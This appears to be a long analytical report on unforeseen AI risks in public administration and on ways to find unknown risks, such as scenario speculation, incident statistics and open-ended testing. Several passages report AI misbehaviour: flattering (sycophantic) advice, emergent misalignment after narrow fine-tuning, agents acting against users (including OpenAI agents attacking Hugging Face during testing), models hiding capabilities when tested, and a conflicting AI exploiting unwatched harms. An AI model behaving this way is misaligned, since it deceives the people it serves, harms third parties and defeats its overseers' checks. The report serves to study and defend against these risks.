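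Robodebt's central error was averaging people's incomes to calculate debts, which produced false debts and did not require AI. A clerk could have made the same error by hand, though far more slowly. Automation let the government apply a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people. Modern AI systems can do that too, but they can also make mistakes that don't come from any rule a person wrote.

### The same mistake everywhere at once

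Suppose a country has 100 benefits offices, and officials in each one have a 5% chance of misreading a new regulation. On average, five offices get it wrong. Claimants and their lawyers can notice, because neighbouring offices decide identical cases differently. Now suppose all 100 offices use one AI model, which also has a 5% chance of misreading the regulation. The average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that no office gets it wrong and a 5% chance that they all do. If they all do, nobody can spot the error by comparing offices, and the appeals tribunal faces twenty times the workload it would expect. One advantage of sharing a model is that a single correction fixes every office once somebody has found the error.

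Researchers call this "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with planting a single crop variety that one disease can wipe out. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Kleinberg and Raghavan with formalising the idea in 2021. They showed that a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each user and still leave society worse off than noisier, independent judgements would.

Buying AI models from several suppliers may not prevent shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. In another collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.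 Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. An agency that buys the two best models available may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Shared errors also make models less reliable at checking one another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

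Forecasting, where AI has some of its best measured results, has the same weakness. Averaging forecasts helps less when their errors are correlated. If *n* equally good forecasters have errors with an average correlation of ρ, their average is about as accurate as that of *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.2, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of about 0.68 among copies of the same model, which makes ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, no better than the 70.2% for a single copy.

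Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to forecast 568 questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for people. By the formula above, the three models together were worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The models were old and did not search for news, so systems that run their own searches may differ more from one another.

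These figures may also exaggerate the problem. Spiro measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models were scored against the same outcomes. Two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors by this measure, even if neither had influenced the other. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that whether models agree "too much" depends on what the researcher expects independent answers to look like, and on which models and questions the researcher compares.

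In a hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. Whether that rate is high depends on the baseline. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have got no interview. If the firms had all judged perfectly and were filling the same kind of job, they would have interviewed the same top quarter, leaving 75% without an interview. Agreement is harmful when firms agree on a mistake, and we can't tell from the exclusion rate alone how often that happened.

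Specialists have foreseen shared errors as a type of failure, but a particular shared error, such as one misread clause in a new regulation, may be unknown to everyone until benefit claims are handled incorrectly. The right expert could warn a benefits agency about the general danger, but no expert could tell it which clause to worry about.

### Losing the skill to check

Most plans for using AI in government leave the final decision to a human official. This protects the public only if the official can recognise bad advice, and people learn to recognise it by doing the work themselves.

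*Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) describes how case workers might lose the ability to handle difficult claims, which they learn from long experience. An assistant that usually gets the answer right saves them time, so they hand over more and more tasks and get less practice at each one. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) adds that the process can reinforce itself. An organisation adopts the technology for its efficiency gains, its staff lose skill, and the loss makes them more dependent on the technology. New recruits are in a worse position than their experienced colleagues because they may never learn to do the job without the assistant.

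A more accurate AI system can lead to worse decisions if officials check its work less carefully. Suppose an AI assistant makes 40 mistakes in every 1,000 cases and officials catch 80% of them, so 8 wrong decisions reach the public. A better version makes 20 mistakes, but officials see so few that they stop looking closely and catch only 30%, so 14 wrong decisions reach the public. Testing the software alone would show an improvement.

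The numbers in that example are invented, and there is little evidence about real officials. The eGovernment paper presents deskilling as a possibility suggested by research on other workers. "When Autonomy Breaks" cites a study of wages and employment in more than 160 countries, but that study concerned skilled production workers, who lost their skills because their jobs disappeared. An official who still reviews 50 cases a day might keep more skill than those workers did. A good assistant might also teach its users by explaining rules they would otherwise have looked up badly or not at all.

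Staff cuts can remove expertise faster than lack of practice does. Caputo points out that the American government is shrinking its expert workforce while telling agencies to adopt AI more quickly. He argues that these two stories belong together, though people usually treat one as being about law and the other about technology. The experts who leave are the best placed to notice when an AI system's answer makes no sense.

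Researchers have published the warning, so an agency that loses its skills this way cannot call the loss unforeseen. But it might not notice the loss until the system fails or meets a case unlike any it has handled before. Until then, each year's figures would show staff deciding more cases in less time.

### Advice that pleases or steers its reader

Developers commonly train language models using people's ratings of their answers. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training makes models more likely to agree with users, whether or not the users are right, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Niu cites a 2023 study that found models systematically agreed with users' stated views, even when those views were wrong. If a minister asks why a failing policy is working, a model may therefore list reasons rather than say that the policy is failing, as a blunt adviser would.

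Niu compares this to an episode at the Chinese court more than 2,000 years ago. The chancellor Zhao Gao presented the emperor with a deer and called it a horse. Some officials agreed, some kept quiet and some said it was a deer. He later had the last group prosecuted, and after that nobody contradicted him. Training that rewards agreement can produce the same silence in an AI model, even though the model has no fear of prosecution. Unlike the officials, who knew the animal was a deer, the reader of a flattering briefing may have no idea that anything is wrong.

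Advice can also steer people without flattering them. Government decisions depend on which documents reach the decision-maker, the order they arrive in, and who writes the first draft. Niu writes that emperors in Tang-dynasty China used palace eunuchs as messengers because the regular bureaucracy was slow. The eunuchs came to decide which reports the emperor saw first, and so which problems he treated as urgent, without always needing to falsify anything.

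If an official asks software to search an archive and summarise the evidence on a policy, and it picks 8 studies out of 40, the official can check whether the summary describes those 8 correctly but has no reason to think about the other 32. The selection may be skewed, either deliberately or by an unintended quirk in the ranking formula. Approving a polished draft takes minutes, while rebuilding the argument from the original papers may take days. Niu argues that under these conditions officials gradually come to approve what the system produces instead of judging the evidence themselves, although the law still says that they decide.

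This argument rests on historical parallels, not on measurements of how officials behave. The best evidence that the drafts need checking is a 2024 study, cited by Niu, in which specialised legal research tools made things up in roughly 17% to 33% of tests, although some providers had claimed to have eliminated the problem. Newer tools may do better. Spiro looked for signs that AI advice had already shifted people's opinions by comparing forecasts on 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and found none. The crowd did move towards what AI models would have said, but no more than expected given that both were moving towards the truth. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled, so a busy official might be easier to influence.

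Sycophancy and selective summaries are known dangers. But one ministry's search tool could still have an accidental slant that nobody knows about, including the ministry and the supplier, because someone would have to read what the tool left out to notice it.

### Governing without many people's cooperation

Zhao Gao staged his test with the deer because he was planning a revolt and feared the court officials would not obey him. Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. Police officers, clerks, engineers and accountants can refuse, delay, resign or tell a journalist, which limits what a ruler can do even where the law does not. AI systems that can do these jobs would weaken that limit.

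Suppose an unlawful order needs 100 officials to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or exposing it. The chance that all 100 go along is 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the order needs only 10 officials, the chance rises to 60%, although each remaining official is as likely to resist as before.

Real officials influence one another, whereas this calculation assumes they decide independently. One refusal may encourage others, or a purge may frighten everyone into complying. Refusal is also a weaker safeguard than the calculation suggests, because a government can ignore or replace the person who objects. Public servants were among those who raised concerns about Robodebt, but the scheme continued for years until a court ruled against it. Officials can also use refusal to obstruct a lawful reform that voters have chosen.

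AI systems might refuse unlawful orders, or keep records that make abuse easier to prove. This would depend on who controlled their training and access to the records. If the person giving the orders controlled both, these safeguards would offer very little protection.

The argument rests on incentives, not on a documented case of a government using AI in this way. The risk itself is easy to foresee, since rulers and their opponents have understood the value of obedient staff for millennia. But people may not foresee the combined effect of many small decisions. A department that automates its payments office to save money has no reason to think of the clerks as a constitutional safeguard, and neither does the next department. Caputo reports that the American government has also made it easier to dismiss some career officials. He is mainly concerned that government will lose expertise, but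 officials who are easier to dismiss may also find it harder to say no.

### Failures that stay out of sight

If a good online service settles each complaint quickly with an automatic apology and a refund, nobody may notice that 10,000 people had the same problem. Journalists and members of parliament often learn about failures from angry constituents, and quick refunds leave fewer people angry. Fewer complaints could therefore mean that the service works well, or that its failures are harder to see.

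Niu's "The Chancellor Trap" looks for signs of this in data from ten advanced industrial democracies between 2016 and 2024. It measures visible failures with the AI Incident Database, a public collection built from news reports and similar sources, and digital administration with a United Nations index of how extensive and sophisticated a country's online public services are. Niu tests whether a higher index in one year is followed by fewer recorded incidents the next year, comparing each country with itself over time and allowing for a general trend across the years.

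The main estimate is −1.004, with a standard error of 0.498. On the index's usual scale of 0 to 1, a rise of 0.1 was associated with a fall of about ten percentage points in the chance that a country had any recorded AI incident in the following year. This result, based on 80 observations, is significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level. A second method gave a result that was significant at the 5% level, but it was limited to 48 observations from the six countries that had incidents in some years and none in others. There was no clear link between the index and the number of incidents per person.

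Niu calls the exercise a plausibility probe and warns that the data cannot establish whether countries with fewer reported incidents hid their failures or had fewer of them. The database also covers AI incidents outside government, so a private company's faulty chatbot can count, although the proposed explanation is about how government offices absorb complaints. Niu writes in the abstract that greater state capacity and digitalisation are "systematically associated" with lower visibility, which is strong wording for such a fragile result. The study makes the idea worth investigating but gives very little reason to believe it yet.

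Niu also cites Robodebt as an example, arguing that the system put the burden of proof on welfare recipients and shielded the cabinet from the consequences of its policy. The evidence fits the first claim better than the second, because the royal commission heard that officials knew about the legal problem, and the later government says ministers heard the warnings repeatedly. Robodebt is therefore better evidence that leaders can ignore a visible failure than that automation hid one from them.

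An American medical case, which Niu mentions briefly, is more convincing. Health providers used an algorithm to identify patients who needed extra care, and it estimated need from the cost of each patient's treatment. If one group gets less treatment for the same illness, this method will rate them as healthier than they are. The algorithm gave sicker Black patients too low a priority, and this went largely unnoticed until outside researchers published an audit in 2019. Any health economist knows that spending differs from sickness, but the people using the scores apparently had not connected that fact to the algorithm. This makes the problem an unknown known, like the smoke from a nuclear war.

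### Models that surprise their makers

An institution could guard against everything described so far and still meet behaviour that the model's developer did not expect. One closely studied example involves fine-tuning, the common practice of training a finished model further on a narrow set of examples to suit it to a particular job. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took a model that had already had safety training and fine-tuned it only on computer code with security flaws. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated remarks such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

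Later studies found the same effect with other kinds of bad advice. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned three copies of a small model, one on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. They asked each copy 168 questions outside its subject, eight times each, and had another AI model grade the answers. An answer counted as misaligned if it made sense but scored very low for good intentions. The medical copy gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the financial copy 34.5% and the sports copy 27.3%. In a small pilot with different questions, a copy trained on sound medical advice gave none in 112 answers.

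Haseeb and Tahir also traced part of the cause of this unexpected behaviour after it had appeared. They found five small components in each copy that contributed strongly to it, and three of the five were in the same place in all three copies. Replacing the five with the original model's versions cut the rate of the behaviour on nine test questions from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial copy, but only from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical one.

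Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that studies of this kind need stronger evidence. They graded one set of answers in several reasonable ways, varying the AI grader and the cut-off, and the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. They also fine-tuned a model on harmless but odd material. Training on unpopular tastes in art and design led to misaligned answers 5.9% of the time, and training on toilet-related themes did so 4.5% of the time. Some misalignment that appears to be learned from bad advice may therefore come from damage to the model's earlier safety training. Haseeb and Tahir found much higher rates, but the two teams used different models and graders, so their figures are not directly comparable.

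The damage from harmless training material may be the more worrying result for institutions, because few would deliberately train a model on bad advice. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers from a chemistry website. The answers users rated worst caused more misalignment, but even the best-rated ones caused some. The fine-tuned models also answered some questions much worse than others. A tax office that fine-tuned a model on its own correspondence and tested it only on tax questions might therefore miss the problem.

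Emergent misalignment comes closer than Robodebt to a risk nobody foresaw. Researchers had reported in 2023 that fine-tuning could weaken a model's safety training, and that even harmless examples could weaken it somewhat. But it was unexpected that bad examples in one narrow field could lead to harmful answers in so many others.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have also behaved unexpectedly outside the laboratory. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, had documented 44 incidents by May 2026 in which agents acted against their users' intentions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined the incident, and Geo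 News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026) took it as a sign that even top developers can miss flaws their models exploit. Developers can know that agents sometimes break out of their limits and still not expect a particular agent to do so at a particular time.

### Would people have done better?

Institutions run by people also fail in ways they did not foresee. British officials planned for the wrong pandemic without AI, and people designed and defended Robodebt. AI's possible failures are therefore an argument against using it only if an institution would suffer more serious surprises with AI than without it.

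To make a fair comparison, researchers would choose at random which of many similar offices rely on AI, then follow all of them for years. Independent investigators would look equally hard for harm in both groups. They would not work only from a list drawn up in advance, because unanticipated harms would not be on it. They would record how bad each failure was, how long it took to discover, whether anyone had warned of it, and whether it affected many offices at once. Comparing average accuracy would not be enough, as the example of the 100 benefits offices shows.

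No one appears to have published such a trial. Existing studies compare people and AI on single tasks, such as writing summaries or forecasting, where AI has made measurable gains. Spiro's study is a partial exception because it examines how errors cluster as well as how large they are. It suggests that AI models are more alike than people are, though the size of the gap is uncertain for the reasons above. Spiro also found that before ChatGPT appeared, people tended to be wrong about the same subjects as the models. That pattern comes from only five broad subject areas and could be chance. If it is real, the models may have learned some of their blind spots from people, and replacing officials with AI would not remove those blind spots.

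There is also little experience from which to judge these risks. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) noted that people's direct experience of AI-enabled public services was still rare. Measuring how often rare failures happen takes a long record. Suppose a serious unforeseen failure happens once in 100 years of an office's work under human management, and AI doubles the rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would need about 2,350 years of office work under human management and as many under AI, or 235 offices of each kind for ten years. This would be enough only if the offices failed independently. If all 235 AI-run offices used the same model, a single flaw could affect them all, and the trial would be closer to observing one institution for ten years than to observing 235.

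## Can unknown risks be found before they cause harm?

People can find some unknown risks before they cause harm by writing detailed stories about disasters, working through combinations that nobody has considered, studying small failures, and testing machines without deciding in advance what to look for. Estimating how many risks remain is much harder. Statistics can help when a technology is stable and has a long record of failures, but AI is changing quickly. AI developers' published policies hardly mention searching for unknown risks, and most AI safety tests check for problems that somebody has already described.

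### From unimagined to listed

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into three classes: those that have happened, those that someone has imagined but that have not happened, and those that nobody has imagined. Catastrophes move between these classes in only one direction. Someone imagines a new disaster, and later it may happen. A disaster can also happen before anyone has imagined it, which is the outcome planners want to avoid.

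Given unlimited time, every possible disaster would happen and so become known. Planners who rely on the historical record tend to treat the worst event so far as the worst that could occur, a mistake the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem. Deliberately imagining possible disasters is supposed to identify them sooner and with less harm.

The scheme assumes that people remember every imagined event and record it in enough detail for others to estimate the damage. Institutions often fail to do this. The story "Torch" contained nothing that war planners could calculate, and the Covid-19 inquiry could not find a national plan for SARS. Institutions therefore need to record imagined dangers in a usable form and keep using those records.

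### A car bomb in Atlanta

The United States already asks insurers to estimate their losses from disasters that have never happened. In 2024 its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program described a hypothetical car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a Tuesday morning. The program specified the street corner, the size of the bomb, the amount of caesium, and the speed and direction of the wind. In the scenario, the wind carries the material about 10 kilometres across a quarter-circle of the city. Insurers had to estimate what they would pay for damaged property, interrupted business and employees' medical care.

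The detail makes the question answerable. An insurer can mark the quarter-circle, an area of about 79 square kilometres, on a map and add up the buildings and workers it insures there. It couldn't do this with a warning about "a terrorist attack on a large city", which doesn't specify the area affected.

Carpenter and colleagues want to extend this exercise to AI and repeat it regularly. Each round has six steps:

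1. An agency, which could be a government body, a charity or an insurance firm, writes one detailed story about a catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters, people who assess risks for insurers, estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile the underwriters update their estimates for the kinds of disaster that have already happened.
4. The agency combines the figures for observed and imagined events into a new estimate of the total risk.
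5. It publishes the story and the figures.
6. It writes another story, and the process starts again.

A new story can lower the estimated loss as well as raise it. In an invented example, a country's past cyber-attacks imply an expected loss of £80 million a year. The agency writes a story about an AI-assisted attack on the power grid. The underwriters give it a 0.5% chance per year and a cost of £6 billion, which adds £30 million and brings the total to £110 million. The agency then writes a story about a different attack on the grid, which the underwriters give a 0.1% chance per year and a cost of £10 billion, or £10 million a year. If the agency treats the two stories as estimates of the same category of risk, it averages them to £20 million, and the total falls to £100 million.

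Each story must describe the events in order, the people and machines involved, and the relevant background. Carpenter and colleagues are especially interested in stories with a turning point, where a different action would have prevented the disaster. In one example, a terrorist uses an AI model's help to make a nerve agent and leaves it in New York subway cars. The company running the model could have noticed the request, security agencies could have checked laboratories, and the transit authority could have warned passengers. These precautions may be worth having even if the underwriters never agree on a probability.

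The Atlanta exercise is a precedent for only part of this procedure. It asked insurers mainly for their losses, which depend on buildings and medical bills that insurers know well. The proposal also needs the probability of an attack, which depends on what people want to do and on what future software will let them do. Touzet and colleagues explain that an assessor has to base estimates on scenarios to get a complete picture of the risk, and needs those estimates to choose between precautions.

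### What an unimaginative analyst misses

*Dark Speculation* also includes a formula for the cost of not speculating. Let λ be the number of imagined catastrophes expected per year and ξ the average loss from each. The expected loss is then λξ a year. An analyst who does not speculate systematically might still notice some of these events. If π is the share she notices (a number between 0 and 1, not the constant from geometry), she counts a loss of πλξ. Her error is

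πλξ − λξ = (π − 1)λξ

If a catastrophe happens once in 50 years on average, λ is 0.02. With an average loss of £10 billion, the expected loss is £200 million a year. An analyst who notices only a quarter of the events makes an error of (0.25 − 1) × 0.02 × £10 billion, or −£150 million a year, so she budgets for only £50 million. For several kinds of catastrophe, the total error is the sum of the errors for each kind.

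The analyst also underestimates how much losses vary from year to year. In this model the variance of the annual loss is λ(σ² + ξ²), where σ measures how much costs vary between catastrophes. If every catastrophe costs exactly £10 billion, the standard deviation of the annual loss is about £1.4 billion, but she calculates £0.7 billion. An insurer that based its reserve on her figure would hold half as much as it intended.

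The formula underestimates the loss she misses if the events she overlooks are worse on average than those she notices, and the worst disasters may be the hardest to imagine. Suppose four possible events each have a 0.5% chance per year and would cost £4 billion, £6 billion, £10 billion and £20 billion. The expected loss is still £200 million. If the analyst notices only the cheapest event, she counts £20 million and misses £180 million, which is £30 million more than the formula predicts.

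The result follows almost directly from its assumptions, since an analyst who counts only a quarter of the expected loss will underestimate it by three quarters. It is also measured against the underwriters' estimate, which may be wrong. If the true rate is once in 500 years rather than once in 50, the expected loss is £20 million a year. The careful speculators' figure of £200 million would then be much further from the truth than the unimaginative analyst's £50 million. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an imagined disaster provides no reality check. They assume that errors in the estimated losses cancel out on average, making the result less precise without biasing it. Nobody can verify that assumption for events that have never happened.

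The analyst may also improve without a formal program, as she reads the news and talks to colleagues. Carpenter and colleagues find that if she does, organised speculation is most valuable at the beginning, when she is missing the most. They advise an agency to commission another story whenever the expected benefit is greater than the cost. If one car-bomb story teaches planners most of what they need to know about car bombs, further stories about them will be less useful. But if technology keeps creating new kinds of danger, the agency may never reach a point where it should stop commissioning stories.

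### When the stories are too frightening

A program that pays people to imagine disasters might make officials unreasonably afraid. Carpenter and colleagues consider what happens when a story raises the estimated risk above a "red line", the level at which a regulator would delay or ban a technology.

Suppose the red line is an expected loss of £500 million a year, and a story describes a disaster costing £10 trillion. If anxious underwriters give it a 1 in 10,000 chance per year, the expected loss is £1 billion and the regulator steps in. If calmer underwriters say 1 in 10 million, the expected loss is £1 million and the regulator does not act. Speculation makes matters worse when both the writers and the underwriters are anxious, because an analyst who never heard the story would not have raised the alarm. Speculation helps when the underwriters are sceptical enough to correct an alarming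 story that the public would otherwise have believed, which is the main reason for keeping writers and underwriters separate.

False alarms are also more likely in the early rounds. If the story above is the first in its category, its £1 billion estimate is the category's average. If it comes after ten others that average £50 million, the new average is about £136 million, well below the red line.

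Both safeguards can also weaken correct warnings. Averaging would dilute a correct warning as much as a false one. Scepticism helps only if underwriters judge the most extreme stories better than the less extreme ones, even though they have the least experience with the most extreme. Independent underwriters can correct for a storyteller's excitement, but they can't supply knowledge that nobody has yet put together. For example, an underwriter in 1960 pricing a story about smoke from a nuclear war would probably have consulted weapons scientists, who thought of fire as a local danger.

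### What speculation leaves out

The estimate cannot include disasters that nobody has imagined, however many rounds the agency completes. The procedure is designed for sudden catastrophes and intentionally excludes harm that builds up gradually. An agency could follow it faithfully and still miss officials' slow loss of skill as they come to depend on AI.

Scenario writers may keep producing variations on familiar disasters, or favour dramatic ones. Carpenter and colleagues suggest using varied teams and auditing how the teams choose their subjects. They argue that even biased speculation is better than none as long as it keeps turning up new scenarios. But they also worry that a planner who has worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about the risks not yet considered. Experiments with fault trees lend this worry some support: people who struggled to list many causes concluded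 that few others existed.

The model treats catastrophes as independent of one another. Real ones may come in clusters, for example when attackers learn of a new software flaw. One failure can also cause others, as when a failed power grid brings down transport and banking. Carpenter and colleagues think the model could be adapted to allow for both.

Publishing the stories creates a different problem, because terrorists could read them. An AI system whose goals conflict with those of its operators could read them too, and it might then choose a harmful action that nobody had described, because people would be watching for the ones in the stories. Keeping some stories secret would reduce these dangers, but it would also keep them from specialists who could correct them.

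### Horizon scanning

Horizon scanning is a regular search through research, news and expert opinion for early signs of new dangers. Unlike storytelling, it depends on evidence that already exists. The recent warning about mirror bacteria is encouraging, but it came from people who understood the biology. A government scanning office would have needed to know which experts to ask.

Scanners can rely less on luck by searching systematically. Wisakanto and colleagues propose starting from what an AI system can do, which subjects it knows about, and what its tools and permissions let it affect. Assessors then consider the dangers these features might create and the parts of society that might suffer. They trace possible paths forwards from the system to a harm and backwards from a harm to the system.

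For example, 20 abilities, 15 subjects and 10 kinds of access make 3,000 combinations. A person who spent ten minutes on each would need 500 hours. AI software could review them first and leave the strangest cases for specialists.

A grid is a good way to find combinations of known things that specialists in separate fields have overlooked. In 1960 a nuclear planner could have listed the products of an explosion down one side (blast, heat, fallout, dust, smoke) and the things they might affect along the top (buildings, people, crops, weather). The square where smoke met weather would have prompted the planner to ask, 22 years early, whether smoke could change the weather. But a grid covers only the items someone thinks to list. The planner would have needed to include smoke, and nobody in 1930 could have added a row for nuclear fission.

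### Small failures and the next surprise

Incident reporting can't prevent the first harm because it starts after something has gone wrong, but small failures sometimes reveal a danger before it causes greater harm. METR's collection of incidents with AI agents gives developers something more specific to investigate than a general fear that AI will disobey people.

A reporting system works best for unknown risks if people can report a bad result without knowing its cause. If they have to choose from a list of ten faults, they will put a new fault in an old category. Someone also has to compare the reports, because 50 offices might each dismiss an odd result that would alarm a person who saw all 50. The reports then have to reach somebody willing to act on them, which did not happen for years with Robodebt.

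A large collection of incidents can also give a rough estimate of what share of future incidents will be of types it doesn't include. The Good–Turing method divides the number of types recorded exactly once by the total number of incidents. If 30 of 200 recorded incidents are the only examples of their type, the method estimates that 30/200, or 15%, of the next incidents will be of a new type.

This works because each incident can be compared with the other 199 as if it had happened last. If it is the only one of its type, the others would not have prepared anyone for it. That is true of 30 of the 200 incidents, or 15%. If the next incident comes from the same source, its chance of being a new type should also be about 15%.

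*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) applies the same idea to testing AI before release, and gives a margin of error. After *t* incidents, someone who wants to be right with probability 1 − δ should add

(1 + √2) × √(ln(4/δ) / *t*)

to the estimate to get an upper limit. With 200 incidents and 95% confidence, this adds about 36 percentage points, so the safe conclusion is only that less than 51% of the next incidents will be of a new type. The margin is deliberately cautious, and the true figure will usually be much closer to 15%. To cut the margin to 5 points, an agency would need about 10,200 incidents. If it wanted one guarantee to cover twelve successive checks, the limit after 200 incidents would rise to about 60%.

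The paper tested methods of this kind in 1,000 simulated evaluations. The simulations drew from a fixed population of sessions already sorted by type of failure, so it was possible to calculate exactly how much each evaluation had missed. Nobody has such a complete list for a real system.

The estimate improves on asking people to guess a probability for "all other problems", which they did badly when shown a shortened fault tree. But it depends on how investigators define a type of incident. The estimate is 100% if they treat every incident as unique and 0% if they file everything under "software error". Two agencies with identical records could therefore get very different estimates, and an agency would have to keep its definitions fixed to learn anything from changes in its estimate over time.

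The estimate also fails when the technology changes. Suppose the 200 incidents all involved chatbots, and half of next year's incidents will involve agents that can spend money and run programs. If 15% of the chatbot incidents and 80% of the agent incidents are of new types, the overall rate will be 47.5%, more than three times the estimate. An agency could not have predicted this from the old records, because they covered only chatbots. It could start a separate count for agents, but it would have few incidents to work from when it most needed the answer.

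The estimate also doesn't measure severity. A misspelt name and a poisoned water supply each count as one incident. A very rare catastrophe adds almost nothing to the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind, so an agency could reduce the estimate to nearly zero and still be exposed to that catastrophe. The method is useful for judging whether testers are still finding new faults at a high rate. If they are, a release may be premature, but a low rate is much weaker evidence that a release is safe.

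### Testing without a checklist

Developers can also look for new failures on purpose. In red-teaming, people try to make an AI system misbehave, usually in ways they have listed beforehand. In a 2024 study, the research organisation RAND had teams play terrorists planning a biological attack, and found that the language models of the time made little difference to their plans. The exercise addressed a danger that RAND had already identified. Carpenter and colleagues raise questions it left open, such as whether the same teams might have found other ways to use a model for mass harm.

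In open-ended testing, testers look for problems without a list of risks to check for. They may let a system work freely, put several systems together, or ask about subjects far from its intended use, and then investigate anything odd. Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by asking questions unrelated to computer code, and a test confined to code would have missed it.

Such testing is uncommon among published benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) sorts 210 safety benchmarks by the kind of risk they address.

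| Kind of risk | Number of benchmarks | Example of what they test |
|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | 170 | Whether a fixed set of prompts gets a model to break its rules |
| Known unknowns | 33 | Whether automatically varied prompts reveal new ways to do so |
| Unknown knowns | 5 | Whether a model fails on data unlike its training data, a problem familiar to specialists but rarely treated as a safety issue |
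| Unknown unknowns | 2 | What unexpected behaviour appears when the tests are not fixed in advance |

One of the two exceptions used a language model to write the tests. It found that some behaviours got worse as models became larger, and that models could show signs of pursuing goals nobody had given them. The other, LLMArena, tested several models together and found that they followed one another instead of judging independently, a behaviour called herding that testing a single model could not have revealed.

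The figure of 2 in 210 somewhat exaggerates the neglect. A benchmark has to give every model the same test so that people can compare the scores, and a fixed test is poorly suited to finding something new. Researchers may do more open-ended work outside benchmarks. Even so, the table is a reason not to treat a high score as general evidence of safety. Yu and colleagues found explicit descriptions of blind spots for only 72 of the benchmarks.

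AI can make open-ended testing much cheaper, which helps find rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a person who reads 200 conversations has a 2% chance of seeing it. An AI auditor that reads 200,000 will see 20 cases on average. Even if it recognises only one in ten as dangerous, it has an 86% chance of flagging at least one.

That calculation assumes that the auditor misses cases at random. If it has the same blind spot as the model it is checking, as AI graders sometimes do, it could read all 20 cases and flag none, and reading more would not help. Auditors built in different ways may help somewhat. Having people read a random sample of conversations would give the auditor's employer an independent check, but only on fairly common faults.

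Human and AI auditors both face two further problems. A model may be able to recognise a test and hide what it can do, so a test that finds nothing doesn't prove the model is harmless. Testing can also cause the harm it is meant to prevent, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. This is a particular risk in open-ended tests, because testers who don't know what a system might do can't be sure how to contain it.

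### What developers have promised

Twelve companies have published safety frameworks, which describe the dangers they test their AI models for and what they will do if they find them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these documents against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was 34%.

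None of the twelve companies scored above 10% on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. A score of 10% means that a document barely acknowledges the subject, and 0% means that it doesn't mention it. Amazon and G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA said it might test for "emerging risks". The other nine companies' frameworks apparently didn't mention the subject. A company could raise its score on most other subjects by copying a competitor, but no competitor had set a good example on this one.

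It would also have been hard to add a newly discovered risk to a company's list. No framework scored above 10% on using red-teaming results to update the company's account of how harm might occur, and nine of the twelve scored 10% or less on watching for new risks after release. OpenAI and Meta do publish criteria for deciding which risks to track, but one criterion is that a risk must be measurable, and new dangers rarely are. Cohere declined to cover some risks because the research on them was too immature. That is a sensible way to avoid acting on every rumour, but it would exclude almost any new danger at first.

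The scores measure written promises, not what companies do. Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming in a 2022 research paper but earned no credit for it because the practice was not in its framework. Companies may also do less than they promise. xAI released Grok 4 without a report on its tests, although it had committed to share such results. Stelling and colleagues work for or with SaferAI, which developed the standard they applied and helped G42 write its framework. However, they publish the reasons for every score so that others can check the scoring.

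California's SB-53 may discourage companies from promising more, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A commitment to search for unknown risks is hard to define and easy to fall short of. Regulators could remove this disincentive by requiring every developer to do the search.

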